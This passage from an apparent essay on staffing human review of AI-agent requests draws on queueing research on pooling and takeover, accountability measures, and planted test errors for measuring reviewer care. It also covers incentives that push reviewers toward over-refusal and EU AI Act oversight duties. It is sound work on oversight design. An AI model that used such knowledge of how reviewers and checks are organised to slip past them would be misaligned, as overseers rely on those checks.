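Takeover is not even necessary for most of the gain. The table applies the same assumptions to several ways of assigning requests.

| Two servers, each 80% busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| Assigned at random, no takeover | 4.00 units |
| Assigned in turn (round robin), no takeover | 2.84 units |
| Assigned to the shorter list, no takeover | 1.96 units |
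| Assigned by any of these rules, with takeover by an idle server | 1.78 units |
| One shared line | 1.78 units |

Assigning each request to the reviewer with the shorter list gives about 92% of the benefit of pooling. If idle reviewers can also take over requests from others, only about 9% of requests change hands, so the person named at the start usually makes the decision.

In bigger teams, some servers will be idle while colleagues have a request waiting, but the idle servers make up a small share of the team. *Join the Shortest Queue with Many Servers* (2015) proves that, in a heavily loaded system, the number of idle servers and the number with exactly one request waiting both grow only in proportion to the square root of the team's size.

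Each takeover also takes extra time if the new reviewer must catch up on what the agent has been doing, and this makes later requests wait longer. *Dynamic routing and jockeying controls in a two-station queueing system* assigns a penalty to every move between queues and another to keeping requests waiting, and describes the rules that minimise the total. In the example, if a review takes ten minutes, a rough calculation suggests that a minute or two of catching up per takeover would cancel the advantage of takeovers over simply using the shorter list.

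Takeover is more useful when a reviewer is ill or stuck on a long case. According to *Comparison of Policies for Routing Customers to Parallel Queueing Systems* (1987), the best way to permanently assign jobs between two servers is to send each arrival to the line with the shortest expected delay, provided that a job's chance of finishing soon doesn't fall as the job goes on. Reviews may not meet this condition, because one that has already taken an hour may be an investigation with several hours to go. The requests behind it then need another reviewer.

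Letting reviewers take over each other's requests without limit can do harm when requests differ greatly in length. Van Dijk and van der Sluis find that, for two servers with equal workloads, full pooling is sure to shorten the wait for both short and long calls only if the long ones last no more than three times as long. They recommend overflow rules instead, with thresholds and priorities for different kinds of call. For example, a reviewer of long requests could help with short ones when she is idle, but her colleague would not take long ones, so a long investigation would never block the line of short requests.

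### When slowness passes work to a colleague

One objection to takeover is that it rewards slow work. In the earlier example of two cashiers, the faster one would finish her own line and then help with her colleague's, so they would split the customers 63 to 57, as in a shared line. Even without takeover, giving new work to whoever has the shorter list encourages people to work slowly. Rothkopf and Rech gave switching between separate lines as one reason to doubt that combining queues always helps, but this switching can also weaken the incentives that separate queues are supposed to create.

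One option is to record, for every takeover, both the reviewer who had the request while it waited and the colleague who decided it. The reviewer stays accountable for the wait, and the colleague becomes accountable for the case. A reviewer with one very difficult request will lose other requests to colleagues through no fault of her own, so a manager would need to look for a pattern over many weeks.

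Another way is to let reviewers take over requests from each other's lists only after a delay or when the lists differ in length by a certain amount. *Chronicles of Jockeying in Queuing Systems* (2024), a survey of queue-switching models, includes some in which customers switch when the difference reaches one, two or some higher number, and others in which they switch only when a server is idle. A stricter rule gives each reviewer more responsibility for her own list but brings back some of the idle time that pooling removes.

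A company could also even out the number of requests afterwards by giving a reviewer an extra new one for each request a colleague takes over from her. Working slowly would then no longer reduce her share. This removes much of the reward for loafing, but it is unfair to someone whose cases are harder than average. The waiting-time results are mathematical, so they cannot show how people would respond to any of these rules.

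### Other ways to restore accountability

A team can also keep an ordinary shared queue and restore accountability in other ways. The measures in the table serve different purposes, and most work with any kind of queue.

| Measure | What it restores | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups whose members see each other's load | A colleague who notices stalling | Chan's doctors stopped foot-dragging when they worked in pairs | Hard to achieve in a large team |
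| A visible backlog for each reviewer | Accountability for the queue | Better queue-length awareness went with faster work online | May push reviewers to hurry |
| One named person added to each team request | Accountability for an unopened request | Meta's randomised experiment, in which changes waited less | The experiment didn't count errors caught |
| A log of who made each decision | Accountability for the case | Mozilla's group requests, which led to fewer errors than individual ones | Has little effect if nobody reads it |
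| Individual feedback | A reason to check carefully when others share the task | Control-room partners who expected feedback found about as many failures as people working alone | Somebody has to know the right answer |

Another option is to make one person accountable for the whole queue, perhaps on a rota. Naming a safety lead was the most reliable remedy in the teams of AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, though that is weak evidence about how people would behave.

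Whoever has this job needs some power over the queue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that several people can share oversight of an AI system if the organisation explicitly assigns each of them tasks and responsibilities. It also warns against giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. The Mayo doctors had a similar complaint about their waiting patients.

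*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer that varies with the risk of the requests. If the load exceeds it, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. The person accountable for the queue could reasonably have the authority to do all three.

### Planting errors to measure care

Giving reviewers feedback on how carefully they work requires cases with a known answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting errors, which can be invented failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses. Before a case is replayed, someone works out the right answer with plenty of time. Comparing that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal workload shows which known kinds of failure they miss.

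A modest number of planted errors can reveal a large loss of care. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer caught 95% of errors and a careless one 75%. Suppose each gets 50 requests a day, one of them planted. After 20 working days, the chance of having missed at least four of the 20 planted errors is 1.6% for the careful reviewer and 77% for the careless one. After 40 days, the chance of having missed at least six of 40 is 1.4% for the careful reviewer and 96% for the careless one. The planted requests would take 2% of the reviewers' time.

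Planted errors need to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. The software also has to block any fake that a reviewer approves. The method measures only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

### Answering for the result or for the check

A reviewer can be accountable for the outcome of her decision or for the process she used to check the request. When harmful errors are rare, outcomes are a poor measure of how carefully she worked. If one real request in a hundred contains an error, the careful reviewer lets through an average of half an error in 1,000 requests and the careless one lets through two and a half. The careful reviewer still has a 39% chance of missing at least one error, and the careless one has an 8% chance of missing none. Even that comparison assumes that someone discovers every mistake and traces it to the right person. The threat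 of malpractice claims did not stop the emergency doctors in Silver's study from hurrying, perhaps because a hurried decision usually does no harm.

Judging reviewers on their process takes luck out of the assessment, but they may learn to do only what the assessor can see. A reviewer can open every document and wait a few minutes without reading closely. Similarly, students who checked circuit boards after a robot looked almost everywhere but missed defects. Planted errors avoid part of this problem because they show whether the reviewer catches mistakes, without waiting for a real accident.

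Accountability can also make people too cautious. A reviewer who gets the blame for harmful approvals, but not for wrong refusals, has a reason to refuse sound requests. In the earlier formula, a six-minute review means 6 minutes of work for the reviewer plus a remaining risk equivalent to 2 more minutes. If refusing has no downside for her, her best choice is to refuse everything unread. She has a reason to read a request only if refusing it unread would be worse for her than 8 minutes of work.

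A company that plants errors should also plant unusual but harmless requests and count how many of them reviewers refuse. Otherwise the reviewer with the best score for catching errors might be the one who refuses the most requests.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act will require an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The organisation will also have to keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

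The same article lets organisations arrange their own staff and resources, so a shared queue seems compatible with the duty as long as the organisation has assigned particular people to the team. The article doesn't require a named person for each waiting request. A company could therefore comply and still have nobody accountable for a request that no reviewer has opened.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on the EU's law website, EUR-Lex, sets the start dates. Rules for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

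Many agents will never fall under these rules. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An agent that orders machine parts for a factory would probably not be among them.

The official standards that are supposed to turn the law into technical detail are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

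For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The control-room experiments suggest that it matters whether the checks are separate.

Article 14 also requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to help overseers stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this duty falls only on the supplier, even though how an organisation arranges the work can also cause over-reliance. The employer decides how many requests a reviewer gets, whether colleagues share them and what happens to someone who takes too long.
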